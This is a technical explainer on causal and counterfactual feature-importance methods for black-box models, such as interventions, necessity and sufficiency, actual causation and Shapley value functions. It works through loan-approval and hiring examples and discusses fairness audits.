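# Explaining black-box predictions by changing their inputs: interventional and counterfactual feature importance

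## What it means for an input to cause a model's output

Interventional feature importance methods explain a machine-learning model's predictions by changing the model's input and recording what happens to the output. Suppose a bank has bought a model that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank may be unable to examine the model's internal workings, but it can submit an application, change one entry, submit it again and compare the two decisions. Counterfactual explanations start with a decision and give a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. Both approaches treat a part of the input as important if altering it alters the output. But "altering" has several meanings, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

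A model can be written as a function f that takes an input x = (x1, …, xn) and returns an output Y = f(x). A black-box model is one whose output anyone can obtain for any input without examining how f computes it. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) describes an analyst explaining such a model by making up inputs, recording the predictions and summarising them. This method works for any model, but the explanation depends on the made-up inputs as well as on f. Two analysts who query the same model with different inputs can therefore reach different explanations without either making a mistake.

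In a table of loan applications, a feature is a column, such as income or district. In a text, it is often a word. An analyst can overwrite either directly. A feature can also be a concept, a property that a text conveys without being tied to particular words. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanation methods, gives gender, race and professional experience as examples. No single word in a CV conveys the candidate's experience, so changing that experience means rewriting the CV, which can easily change other things too. Images raise the same difficulty. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) proposes learning a causal graph over the predictions and a set of interpretable features, to separate possible causes of a prediction from features that may merely accompany it.

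### Observing and intervening

Take a lender whose model approves every applicant with a high income and refuses everyone else. The application form also has a field for district, on which f does not depend at all. Of 1,000 applicants from district A, 80% have high incomes; of 1,000 from district B, 20% do. The lender therefore approves 800 people in A and 200 in B. In the usual notation for averages,

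E[Y | district = A] = 0.8 and E[Y | district = B] = 0.2.

A journalist with a log of these decisions would find a gap of 60 percentage points and might well conclude that the model penalises people for living in B. Now go back to the 2,000 applications, change only the district field and resubmit them. No decision changes. With every field set to A the lender approves 1,000 applicants, and with every field set to B it approves the same 1,000:

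E[Y | do(district = A)] = E[Y | do(district = B)] = 0.5.

The expression do(X = x) denotes an intervention that sets X to x, whatever value it would otherwise have had. The individual effect of the field is the change in output when an analyst changes the field in one application. This effect is zero for everybody, so the average effect, the mean of the individual effects over the population, is also zero.

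The two calculations differ in whose incomes they use. Observing averages f over the incomes of people who live in A, and intervening averages it over everyone's. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write out the general case for a system with three inputs, whose values go together because of a common cause:

E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = ∫ E[Y | x1, x2, x3] p(x2, x3) dx2 dx3.

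Replacing p(x2, x3) with p(x2, x3 | x1) in the formula gives the observational average instead. The intervention removes the dependence between X1 and the other two inputs but preserves the dependence between X2 and X3.

The journalist could have reached the right answer from the log alone by comparing applicants with similar incomes. In both districts, the lender approves every high earner and no low earners. This method works only if the log includes income and the journalist thinks to make that comparison, but someone who can query the model needs neither condition to hold.

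### Why the numbers come apart

The log also leaves open why income and district go together. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, a survey of the causal theory behind much of this work, expresses such reasons as a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the modeller leaves unexplained. His simplest example has a disease X and a symptom Y:

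x = uX
y = βx + uY

Pearl reads the second line as an assignment that runs one way only, from x and uY to y. Treated as algebra, it could also be solved for x, which would make the symptom look like a cause of the disease. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with one that sets it to a constant, leaving the other equations unchanged, and solving. Suppressing the symptom, do(Y = 0), replaces the second line with y = 0. The first line is unchanged, so the disease is no less severe. We could not have learned this from the joint statistics of symptoms and diseases. Pearl's general rule is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

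At least two structural causal models fit the lender's figures. In one, high earners move to district A because they can afford it. Income is then a confounder, a common cause of the feature in question (district) and of something else that affects the output (the income figure on the form). In another, employers in A pay better, so living there raises a person's income. Income is then a mediator, a variable through which one feature affects the output by changing another.

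Both stories produce the same approval rates, 80% in A and 20% in B, and under both, overwriting the district field doesn't change the model's output. They differ in what happens when people move. If income sorts people into districts, the model will still refuse a rejected applicant who moves from B to A. If, in the extreme case, district causes the entire difference in incomes, moving all of B's residents to A would raise their approval rate from 20% to 80%. The same model and data are therefore compatible with a real-world effect of zero or of 60 percentage points.

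### One case at a time

A refused applicant wants to know whether her own application would have succeeded if her income had been higher, and averages are little help with that. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the three standard steps for answering such questions with a structural causal model. The first, abduction, is to infer the noise terms from what actually happened. The second, action, is to replace the equation for the variable in question with its new value. The third, prediction, is to recompute the other variables using the inferred noise.

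*Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) works through an example with three variables, whose equations amount to

X1 = U1
X2 = 0.5·X1 + U2
X3 = 0.7·X1 + 0.4·X2 + U3

Suppose we observe X1 = 0.5, X2 = 1 and X3 = 1.5, and want to know what X3 would have been had X2 been 2. The abduction step gives U1 = 0.5, U2 = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and U3 = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. The action step sets X2 = 2, and the prediction step then gives X3 = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

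X1 is a confounder in this system because it affects both X2 and X3. The same equations can therefore show how much the results of observing, intervening and reasoning about a single case differ. Suppose the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Question | Infer the noise? | Replace the equation for X2? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is X3 on average in cases where X2 happens to be 2? | Yes, from X2 = 2 | No | 1.36 |
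| What is X3 on average if someone sets X2 to 2 in every case? | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| What would X3 have been in the observed case, had X2 been 2? | Yes, from all three values | Yes | 1.90 |

Cases where X2 happens to be 2 also tend to have a high X1, about 0.8 on average, which adds 0.56 to the first answer. The last answer is the highest because this case has large noise terms, which the counterfactual preserves. The middle columns follow the general rule in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) that the procedure answers observational questions without the action step, and interventional questions with action but no abduction.

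Pearl arranged these questions as a ladder. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers studying the internals of language models often collect evidence on one rung and state conclusions on a higher one. They also argue that claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt, under an intervention nobody carried out, remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

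Causal effects are much easier to determine for changes to a model's input, because we can carry out the intervention. Pearl points out that nobody can test the same death both with and without the treatment, but we can run a deterministic model on the same application with and without a change. When every input is recorded, there is no noise to infer, so the individual effect of changing an entry is f(x′) − f(x), where x is the original input and x′ is the changed one.

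Noise matters again when the model picks its output partly at random, or when the change concerns a concept or a real attribute, because we must then work out what else would have been different. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that such answers depend strongly on the structural causal model, including how the noise enters it. The three-step recipe, which keeps the background conditions of the actual case and overrides one of the causal laws, is itself a convention. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts it with a reading that keeps the laws and lets the background differ, so that "had her income been higher" would mean that something earlier in her life had gone differently. Loftus and colleagues and Toker and colleagues both use the three-step recipe.

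### The attribute and the entry on the form

Much of the confusion about the lender goes away once there are two symbols for district. Janzing and colleagues write X̃j for the attribute that a person really has and Xj for the value that somebody feeds to the algorithm. Normally the two are equal. An intervention on the input breaks the link: Xj takes the new value, and X̃j stays what it was. The applicant still lives in B, and only the form now reads A. If T is the set of inputs under intervention, the effect on the output follows from

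E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. The right-hand side contains no theory of who lives where or why. The only causal knowledge it needs is that inputs cause the output, and this holds by construction, since f computes Y from them. Janzing and colleagues do not claim much novelty for this. They find all their ideas, at least implicitly, in earlier work by Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*.

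This account is simple but limited, because Y is only the output of a program. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the effect of changing a model's input "inherently association". They mean the effect on the real outcome that the model predicts, whereas Janzing and colleagues mean the effect on the model's output, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Suppose a model estimates the probability of an infection from a patient's symptoms. Changing "fever: yes" to "fever: no" lowers the estimate, which is a real effect on the output, but treating the patient's fever does not remove the infection.

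Cheng and colleagues look for conditions under which a feature's effect on the model's output would show that the feature directly causes the outcome, and find that unobserved features limit what anyone can conclude. Partial dependence plots also need conditions for a causal reading. Such a plot shows the model's average output as one input varies and the others stay as recorded. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a result by Zhao and Hastie that the plot estimates the feature's causal effect in the world if the other inputs satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. Roughly, none of the other inputs may be an effect of the feature, and together they must block every path by which a common cause could link the feature to the outcome. An analyst who has only the model and a table of data cannot check whether the inputs meet this criterion.

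### What to put in, and what to change with it

A model's inputs cause its output by construction, so no experiment is needed to show that they do. The analyst still has to decide two things that the model f does not determine.

Whether an input caused a model's output depends partly on the value that replaces it. Suppose a lender counts an income of 30,000 or more as high and approves an applicant who earns 40,000. The lender would still approve her if she earned 35,000, but not if she earned 20,000. As Janzing and colleagues say of inputs in general, it makes no sense to ask whether her income was responsible for the approval until someone specifies what it should have been instead. An analyst can choose a single baseline or average over values drawn from a population, as methods based on Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among features) commonly do. An analyst can also solve for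 the replacement value by searching for the nearest input that reverses the decision.

The other decision is what else should change with the input. In an example from Loftus and colleagues, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S. Without noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². If a model has learned the salary equation exactly, and P rises from 0.5 to 1 while funding stays at 0.25, the predicted salary falls by 0.75. If funding instead changes according to the first equation, it rises to 2 and the predicted salary rises by 1. The sign of the effect therefore depends on whether the analyst lets the mediator, F, change.

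Another drawback of holding F fixed is that it can create off-distribution inputs, unlike any in the model's training data. In the data Loftus and colleagues simulated, funding scatters around 2P³ with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a graduate with P = 1 and F = 0.25 lies almost nine standard deviations from the typical case. When they fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to such data, its predictions rose with P at fixed funding, although salary falls in the true equation. Off-distribution inputs may well be the reason.

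Loftus and colleagues argue that explanations which ignore causal relations among the inputs can be irrelevant or misleading for real-world purposes, such as deciding how to regulate a system. Janzing and colleagues would leave the other inputs unchanged, because they want to know what the algorithm does with each one. The two positions are close, though, because Loftus and colleagues prove that the partial dependence plot, which also leaves the other inputs unchanged, shows the direct causal effect of an input, excluding any effect that passes through mediators. To get the total effect, an analyst must add a causal model of the inputs, and any error in that model carries over into the explanation.

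Some inputs cannot be changed without changing others. Loftus and colleagues mention a table that contains population, GDP and GDP per capita. Changing any one of these columns requires changing at least one of the others.

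## Choosing the causal question

A lender's form has yes-or-no entries for a high income and for a guarantor, who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. An applicant with both gets her loan and wants to know how much the guarantor mattered. She would have got the loan without the guarantor if the lender approves anyone with a high income OR a guarantor, but not if it requires a high income AND a guarantor. Yet under the OR rule, a guarantor is enough to get anyone a loan, so it would be strange to call that entry unimportant. "How important is this feature?" can mean several things, and the answers differ even for rules this simple.

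Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 100 have both a high income and a guarantor, 300 have only the income, 200 have only the guarantor and 400 have neither. The OR rule approves 600 people and the AND rule approves 100.

### One applicant, everybody, or a group

The narrowest question concerns a single input. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, define the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of changing a feature T to the value t′ as

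ICaCE = E[f(x′) | x, do(T = t′)] − f(x),

where x is the actual input and x′ is the input as it would have been with T = t′. The formula contains an average because there are many ways to change a concept, such as tone, within one text. For an entry on a form, with the other entries left alone, there is only one x′ and the formula reduces to f(x′) − f(x). Taking away our applicant's guarantor has an effect of 0 under OR and −1 under AND. This is the number to give somebody who asks about her own decision.

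Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average version for a feature that is either present or absent:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(T = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(T = 0)].

If everyone had a guarantor, the OR rule would approve all 1,000 applicants, and if nobody had one it would approve 400, so the average effect is 0.6. The AND rule would approve 400 and none, so its average effect is 0.4. An average suits an auditor judging a model as a whole. Goyal and colleagues tested their average-effect measure on a neural network that sorted pictures of bars into horizontal and vertical. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, but the network learned to ignore colour. Swapping the colours therefore had an effect of zero, while TCAV, an earlier method based on correlation, gave colour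 a score of 1.0.

Opposite effects on different groups can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model approves older applicants only if they have a guarantor and younger applicants only if they don't. With equal numbers of older and younger applicants, the average effect of having a guarantor is zero, even though changing this input would reverse every decision.

Sometimes the people who matter are those who already have the feature, or those who lack it. The effect among those who have it is

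E[f(x with T = 1) − f(x with T = 0) | T = 1],

and conditioning on T = 0 instead gives the effect among those who lack it. A lender thinking of abolishing guarantors should look at the 300 people who have one. Under OR, 200 of them would lose their loans (0.67), and under AND, 100 would (0.33). A charity that finds guarantors for people should look at the other 700, of whom 400 would gain a loan under OR (0.57) and 300 under AND (0.43).

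Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, point out that the do-operator alone cannot express a question about a group defined by what actually happened, such as how many refused applicants would have been approved had they chosen to repay over 24 months. Someone who has the refused applications and can query the model can answer this by resubmitting them with a 24-month repayment period. Their system, LEWIS, is designed for people who have only past decisions and a causal diagram. In general it can only put bounds on such answers, but it can compute them exactly if raising the feature's value never turns an approval into a refusal and the diagram shows which variables to adjust for.

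### Direct and total effects

A rise in income may also raise an applicant's savings, and an analyst has to say whether the effect of income includes that. The direct effect keeps each mediator at its actual value m. The total effect lets it move to the value m(t′) that it would take after the change:

direct effect = f(t′, m) − f(t, m)
total effect = f(t′, m(t′)) − f(t, m).

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a lender that approves anyone whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 because her total is only 200,000. If her savings stay fixed, she needs an income of just over 100,000. If they grow with her income, each extra pound of income adds 2.5 to her total, so she needs just over 85,000.

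The direct effect is the right measure of whether the model itself uses the income entry. The total effect is better for advice, but Beckers notes that such advice can backfire. An applicant who hears that 85,000 is enough may conclude that her savings don't matter, spend them, and be refused again. Beckers would therefore attach to each explanation a list of the variables that nobody may interfere with if the explanation is to remain valid.

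### Necessity and sufficiency

A guarantor is sufficient but not necessary for approval under OR, and necessary but not sufficient under AND. Few real models follow such simple rules, so several authors have defined necessity and sufficiency as probabilities, though not all use the same definitions.

Galhotra and colleagues adapt definitions from Pearl. Write Y = 1 for approval and Y(T←0) for the decision after do(T = 0). Then

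necessity = P(Y(T←0) = 0 | T = 1, Y = 1)
sufficiency = P(Y(T←1) = 1 | T = 0, Y = 0).

Necessity therefore concerns approved people who have the feature, and helps explain why they were approved. Sufficiency concerns refused people who lack it, and helps them find a change that would get them approved. For a loan model trained on a German credit dataset, LEWIS estimated a 28% chance that a refused applicant would have been approved if the loan had been for furniture, and a 53% chance that an approved applicant would have been refused if his credit history had been worse.

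Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use P(Y = 1 | T = 1) for sufficiency and P(T = 1 | Y = 1) for necessity. They compare these to the precision and recall of somebody who predicts approval from the guarantor alone. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) for sufficiency. For the guarantor, the definitions give:

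| Definition | In words | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, Galhotra and colleagues | Share of approved people with a guarantor who would fail without one | 0.67 | 1 |
| Necessity, Watson and colleagues | Share of approved people who have a guarantor | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, Galhotra and colleagues | Share of refused people without a guarantor who would succeed with one | 1 | 0.43 |
| Sufficiency, Mothilal and colleagues | Share of everybody who would succeed if all had a guarantor | 1 | 0.40 |
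| Sufficiency, Watson and colleagues | Share of people with a guarantor who succeed | 1 | 0.33 |

All three sufficiency figures under AND are correct. Each is the share of high earners in some group, and in this population people with guarantors are less likely to earn a lot. A sufficiency score is hard to interpret unless its author names the population. Watson and colleagues let the analyst choose the population, and in their own experiments they often build one by swapping values in and out of a single input.

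The table also helps explain what an average effect leaves out. If having a guarantor never hurts, a result of Galhotra and colleagues implies that the average effect equals P(T = 1, Y = 1) × necessity + P(T = 0, Y = 0) × sufficiency, where necessity and sufficiency are their two scores. For OR this is 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, and for AND it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.4. Someone who sees only the 0.6 cannot tell whether the feature is nearly always necessary, nearly always sufficient, or a bit of both.

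AND rules also occur in language. Watson and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to classify film reviews. It wrongly classified the fragment "read book forget movie" as positive. Replacing any one of "read", "forget" or "movie" with the neutral word "plate" made the classification negative, while keeping all three made it positive regardless of what happened to "book". So each of the three words was necessary for the positive classification, and they were sufficient only together.

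Popular importance scores don't reliably find necessary or sufficient features. Mothilal and colleagues tested two widely used scoring methods, LIME and SHAP, on models of income and credit risk. On two of their three datasets, changing features outside the top three gave more ways to reverse decisions than changing any one of the top three. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports a similar failure for many common methods, and argues that explanations based only on necessity or only on sufficiency miss important features.

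### Why "would it have happened without it?" fails

The simplest test of a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the output would have been different without it. Under AND, our applicant's income and her guarantor both pass. Under OR, her approval is overdetermined, meaning that either one would have been enough. Removing just one changes nothing, so neither passes the test and her approval appears to have no cause.

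For refusals, the same problem arises under the AND rule instead, where the lender requires both a high income and a guarantor. An applicant with neither can add either one and still be refused, so if she tries one change at a time, she will conclude that the lender considers neither.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation repairs this by looking for dependence in altered circumstances. In the restatement by Mothilal and colleagues for a model's inputs, a set of feature values is an actual cause of the output if

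- the input has those values and the model gives that output;
- there is some setting of other features under which the output stays the same with those values and changes with different ones; and
- no smaller part of the set meets both conditions.

Under the OR rule, approval would depend on the applicant's income if she had no guarantor. Her income is therefore an actual cause of the approval, and by the same reasoning, so is her guarantor.

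Their own example mixes the two rules. A model outputs 1 if 0.4·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·x3 is at least 0.5, and all three features equal 1. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the sum from 0.6 to 0.2 and changes the output. Setting x2 to 0 lowers the sum only to 0.5, so the output stays 1, because x3 still contributes 0.1. All three features are actual causes, but only x1 passes the but-for test for this input.

Halpern's later version of the definition is stricter because it lets an analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Our OR applicant has a guarantor, so the cause is now her income and the guarantor together, rather than her income alone. When every entry can change independently, applying this definition amounts to finding a smallest set of entries whose joint change reverses the decision, which is close to searching for the nearest counterfactual.

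Holding things fixed matters more when there are steps between input and output. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) discusses preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and also stops a backup from producing it. Suppose our lender checks the guarantor only when the applicant's income is low. The applicant's income was high enough to get her the loan, so the lender never checked her guarantor. The but-for test doesn't identify her income as a cause, because if it had been low, the lender would have checked the guarantor and approved her anyway. If we hold fixed that the lender never checked, her approval depends on her income, so her income is a cause and her guarantor is not.

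But this lender makes the same decision as the plain OR rule on every application, so querying cannot distinguish them, even though the causes differ. Because actual causation can depend on how a model reaches its output, a black-box explanation cannot always determine it.

Beckers instead starts from sufficiency. In this account, an actual cause is part of a minimal sufficient explanation that would not be sufficient if the cause had some other value. Under the lender's 225,000 rule, an applicant with an income of 250,000, an initial deposit of 50,000 and therefore savings of 125,000 would get the loan on her savings even if she earned nothing. Her income is also enough by itself, but an income of 200,000 would not be, so earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause. Knowing this is useful to her if she is thinking of taking a lower-paid job and spending the savings.

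The requirement about alternatives excludes cases like a fire that sets off the sprinklers, which then save the building. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building to survive. But having no fire would be a better guarantee, so the fire is not a cause of its survival.

Watson and colleagues object that Mothilal and colleagues have to assume features are independent. They also reject a claim by Galhotra and colleagues that explanations based on correlation are "incorrect and misleading". They argue that people often use "necessary" and "sufficient" without meaning anything causal. Beckers objects that sufficiency, as both Watson and Galhotra define it, lets other variables respond freely. For example, an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 count as sufficient because they produce savings of 40,000, which lead to approval. But if the applicant then spends 20,000,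 the lender will refuse her.

Most of this seems to be a disagreement about purpose. Beckers proves that if no input causes another, the competing notions of complete sufficiency coincide, as they do in the OR column of the table. The choice between them matters little for a question about what f does with entries that an analyst can set at will, but it matters a great deal for advice to somebody whose savings depend on her income.

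Even two necessary conditions need not seem equally important. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, consider a computing service that fails only when two components fail together. One component fails 10% of the time and the other 80%. They score a set C of variables by how far fixing it goes towards making the observed outcome y certain:

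score(C) = 1 − log P(Y = y | do(C)) / log P(Y = y).

When the service fails, the rare fault scores 0.9 and the common one 0.1, although repairing either would have prevented the failure. An engineer may well want that ranking, but it depends on how often the parts fail as well as on how the service combines them.

### When the model's causes are also the world's

The analysis so far concerns causes of the model's output. Whether these are also causes in the world depends on how the model learned its rule. In Beckers's example, customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. All of them qualify for loans, so a model trained on past applications might learn to approve anyone with a box. Ticking the entry for a box would then affect the model's output. But advising an applicant to rent one would be absurd, because the lender actually decides based on income and savings.

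Cheng and colleagues prove that a feature has a non-zero average effect on the model exactly when it directly causes the outcome, provided that four things are true:

- the statistical independences in the data match those implied by the causal graph;
- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly;
- no relevant variable is missing; and
- none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.

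A model that diagnoses an infection from a fever violates the last condition, because the infection causes the fever. The paper's example of a misleading effect, a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales, violates the third, because hot weather increases both. Even when all four conditions hold, the result covers only direct causes. If a district raises its residents' incomes, for example, the result would show no effect of the district for a model that uses only income.

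Cheng and colleagues relax the condition about missing variables. If an unrecorded cause has a recorded parent or effect, that recorded variable will show a non-zero effect and can serve as a proxy for the cause. Some unrelated features also show effects, but testing whether each is independent of the outcome removes many of them. If the unrecorded cause has no recorded parent or effect, they advise against any causal interpretation. Somebody who has bought a black-box model usually cannot tell which case applies, or whether the model's probabilities are right.

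Other importance scores can mislead even under good conditions. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, construct an outcome that is the sum of three independent causes plus noise. A fourth variable is the sum of the same causes plus separate noise, and has no influence on the outcome. A regression on all four variables would give the fourth a coefficient of zero, so changing it would, correctly, not change the prediction. But when Shapley values are used to divide up the explained variance, the fourth variable gets 0.26 and each real cause gets 0.16, because Shapley values also count what a variable would contribute to models that lack some of the real causes.

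### Race, sex and the name on a CV

Goyal and colleagues assume that it is possible to change one concept without changing the others. They admit that this can fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. They would ideally measure the effect of maleness on a classifier that detects doctors by replacing each man in a picture with a woman in the same clothes and position. Their definition of the average effect also depends on the process that produces the images, so different ways of making the swap can give different effects.

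Changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" at the top of a CV is a precise, repeatable intervention. But in the United States, the new name suggests a different race, and perhaps also a different social class and age. If the model's score for the CV drops, we know that the name change caused the drop, but not which of these associations was responsible.

Epidemiologists have argued over the same problem. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, object that "the effect of obesity" is too vague to estimate, because people can reach the same weight by diet or by exercise, with different effects on health. The remedy is to describe the intervention more fully, until any remaining vagueness makes no difference. By that standard, the effect of one name rather than another on a model's score is a good causal question, but "the effect of race" is too vague, at least until the intervention is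 specified.

Some statisticians say that race and sex cannot be causes, since nobody can assign them. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, thinks this misses the point, because experimenters can manipulate the signs of race. She objects instead that race is more than its signs. In her view, it is a social category made up partly of the neighbourhoods, schools and treatment that go with it, so comparing two people who are "identical except for race" is incoherent. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, extend this to causal diagrams. An arrow from sex to another attribute implies that one could change each separately, but in their view some of those attributes are part of what sex is as a social category.

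Audit studies test for racial discrimination even though an experimenter can't change anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent made-up CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, justify such designs by defining the treatment as what the decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can change. A black-box model is easier to audit than an employer because an analyst can submit the same CV under hundreds of names. Some of these names can suggest the same race but different classes, so the analyst can begin to separate the effect of perceived race from that of perceived class.

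I think the critics' argument weakens a null result much more than a positive one. If a model gives the same CV a lower score under a black-sounding name, that is a troubling fact about the model, whatever race turns out to be. If the scores match, the model may still penalise the school or the postcode that the audit held fixed. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set prices by how close customers lived to its competitors' stores. Poorer customers tended to live further away and paid more, but nobody could have tested the effect of income by changing an entry, because income was not an input.

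An audit can also find no effect because the outcome is overdetermined. In a hiring example from Beckers, Billy rejects every religious applicant and Cindy rejects everyone who is not religious. Changing an applicant's religion never changes the outcome, so the process passes a fairness test that asks only whether the decision would have been different. Beckers would still call the process unfair, because Billy rejects a religious applicant for her religion, which makes it an actual cause of her rejection.

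## Scoring features by replacing their values

Changing one entry at a time misses the causes of overdetermined decisions, such as the approval of an applicant with both a high income and a guarantor under the OR rule. One remedy is to average what each entry adds to every combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley devised one such average, the Shapley value, in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a method and software package that made the Shapley value one of the most popular ways to explain black-box models.

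### Dividing up a prediction

Treat the features of one input as players who arrive one at a time, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S have arrived. A feature i that arrives just after S adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This amount depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order of arrival. With n features there are n! orders, and in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of them the features ahead of i are exactly those in S. The score of feature i is therefore

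φi = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

The earlier model outputs 1 if 0.4·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·x3 is at least 0.5. For an input in which all three features equal 1, the features are added one at a time, and any feature not yet added counts as 0. Adding x1 changes the output from 0 to 1 whenever it is added second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. Adding x2 does so only in the order x1, x2, x3, and adding x3 only in the order x1, x3, x2. The scores are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

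The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between v with every feature and v with none, which is 1 here.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set, like x2 and x3, get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two simpler functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

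Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) quotes a game-theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient".

The formula also takes a lot of computing, since 20 features form more than a million sets. Most software estimates the scores from a sample of these sets. For models made of decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP can calculate exact scores quickly.

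### What stands in for a missing value

A player can be absent from a game, but a model usually needs a number for every feature. The analyst therefore needs a rule, called the value function, for filling in the features that haven't been added yet. In the five versions below, x is the input to explain, X is a random input from the population, and "rest" means the features outside S.

- **Fixed baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). The missing values come from a single reference input b, such as all zeros.
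- **Marginal, or interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. They come from people drawn at random from the whole population.
- **Conditional, or observational:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. They come from people who share the values in S.
- **Causal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. They respond to the values in S only where a causal graph of the features says they would.
- **Plausible inputs:** they come from a second model, which has learned to complete partial inputs realistically.

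With a perfect completion model, this method would give the same scores as the conditional version. It is listed separately because in practice its scores depend on how good the completion model is.

Janzing and colleagues show how much the choice matters with a simple model, f(x1, x2) = x1. The two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model ignores x2. Its average output is 1/2 and its output at (1, 1) is 1, so there is a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two inputs.

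The marginal and conditional versions of v are both 1/2 with no features, 1 with x1 alone and 1 with both features. They differ for x2 alone. Everyone with X2 = 1 also has X1 = 1, so the conditional value is 1, but the marginal version draws X1 from the whole population, which gives 1/2.

Suppose we add the features one at a time. If we add x1 first, it contributes 1/2 and x2 contributes 0 under both versions. If we add x2 first, x2 contributes 1/2 and x1 contributes 0 under the conditional version, while x2 contributes 0 and x1 contributes 1/2 under the marginal version. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 and x2 conditional scores of 1/4 each, and marginal scores of 1/2 and 0, respectively.

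Computing a causal value function requires knowing why the inputs are equal. If X1 causes X2, or something else causes both, setting X2 to 1 doesn't affect X1, which still averages 1/2. If X2 causes X1, setting X2 to 1 makes X1 equal 1 too.

| Value function | v with x2 alone | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
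| Causal, X1 causes X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, X2 causes X1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Plausible inputs | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The fixed-baseline scores add up to 1 because the output at (0, 0) is 0. With a baseline of (1, 1), both scores would be 0.

The conditional scores satisfy the dummy property even though they give x2 credit and the model ignores it, because the property applies to the value function v rather than the model f. Under the conditional version of v, x2 adds value when it is added first because it reveals x1. Shapley's theorem guarantees a fair division of v, but it doesn't guarantee that v describes the model.

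### The model or the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are difficult to compute, so they used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averages are the right quantity because they give the average output after an intervention on the inputs. They wrote their paper partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

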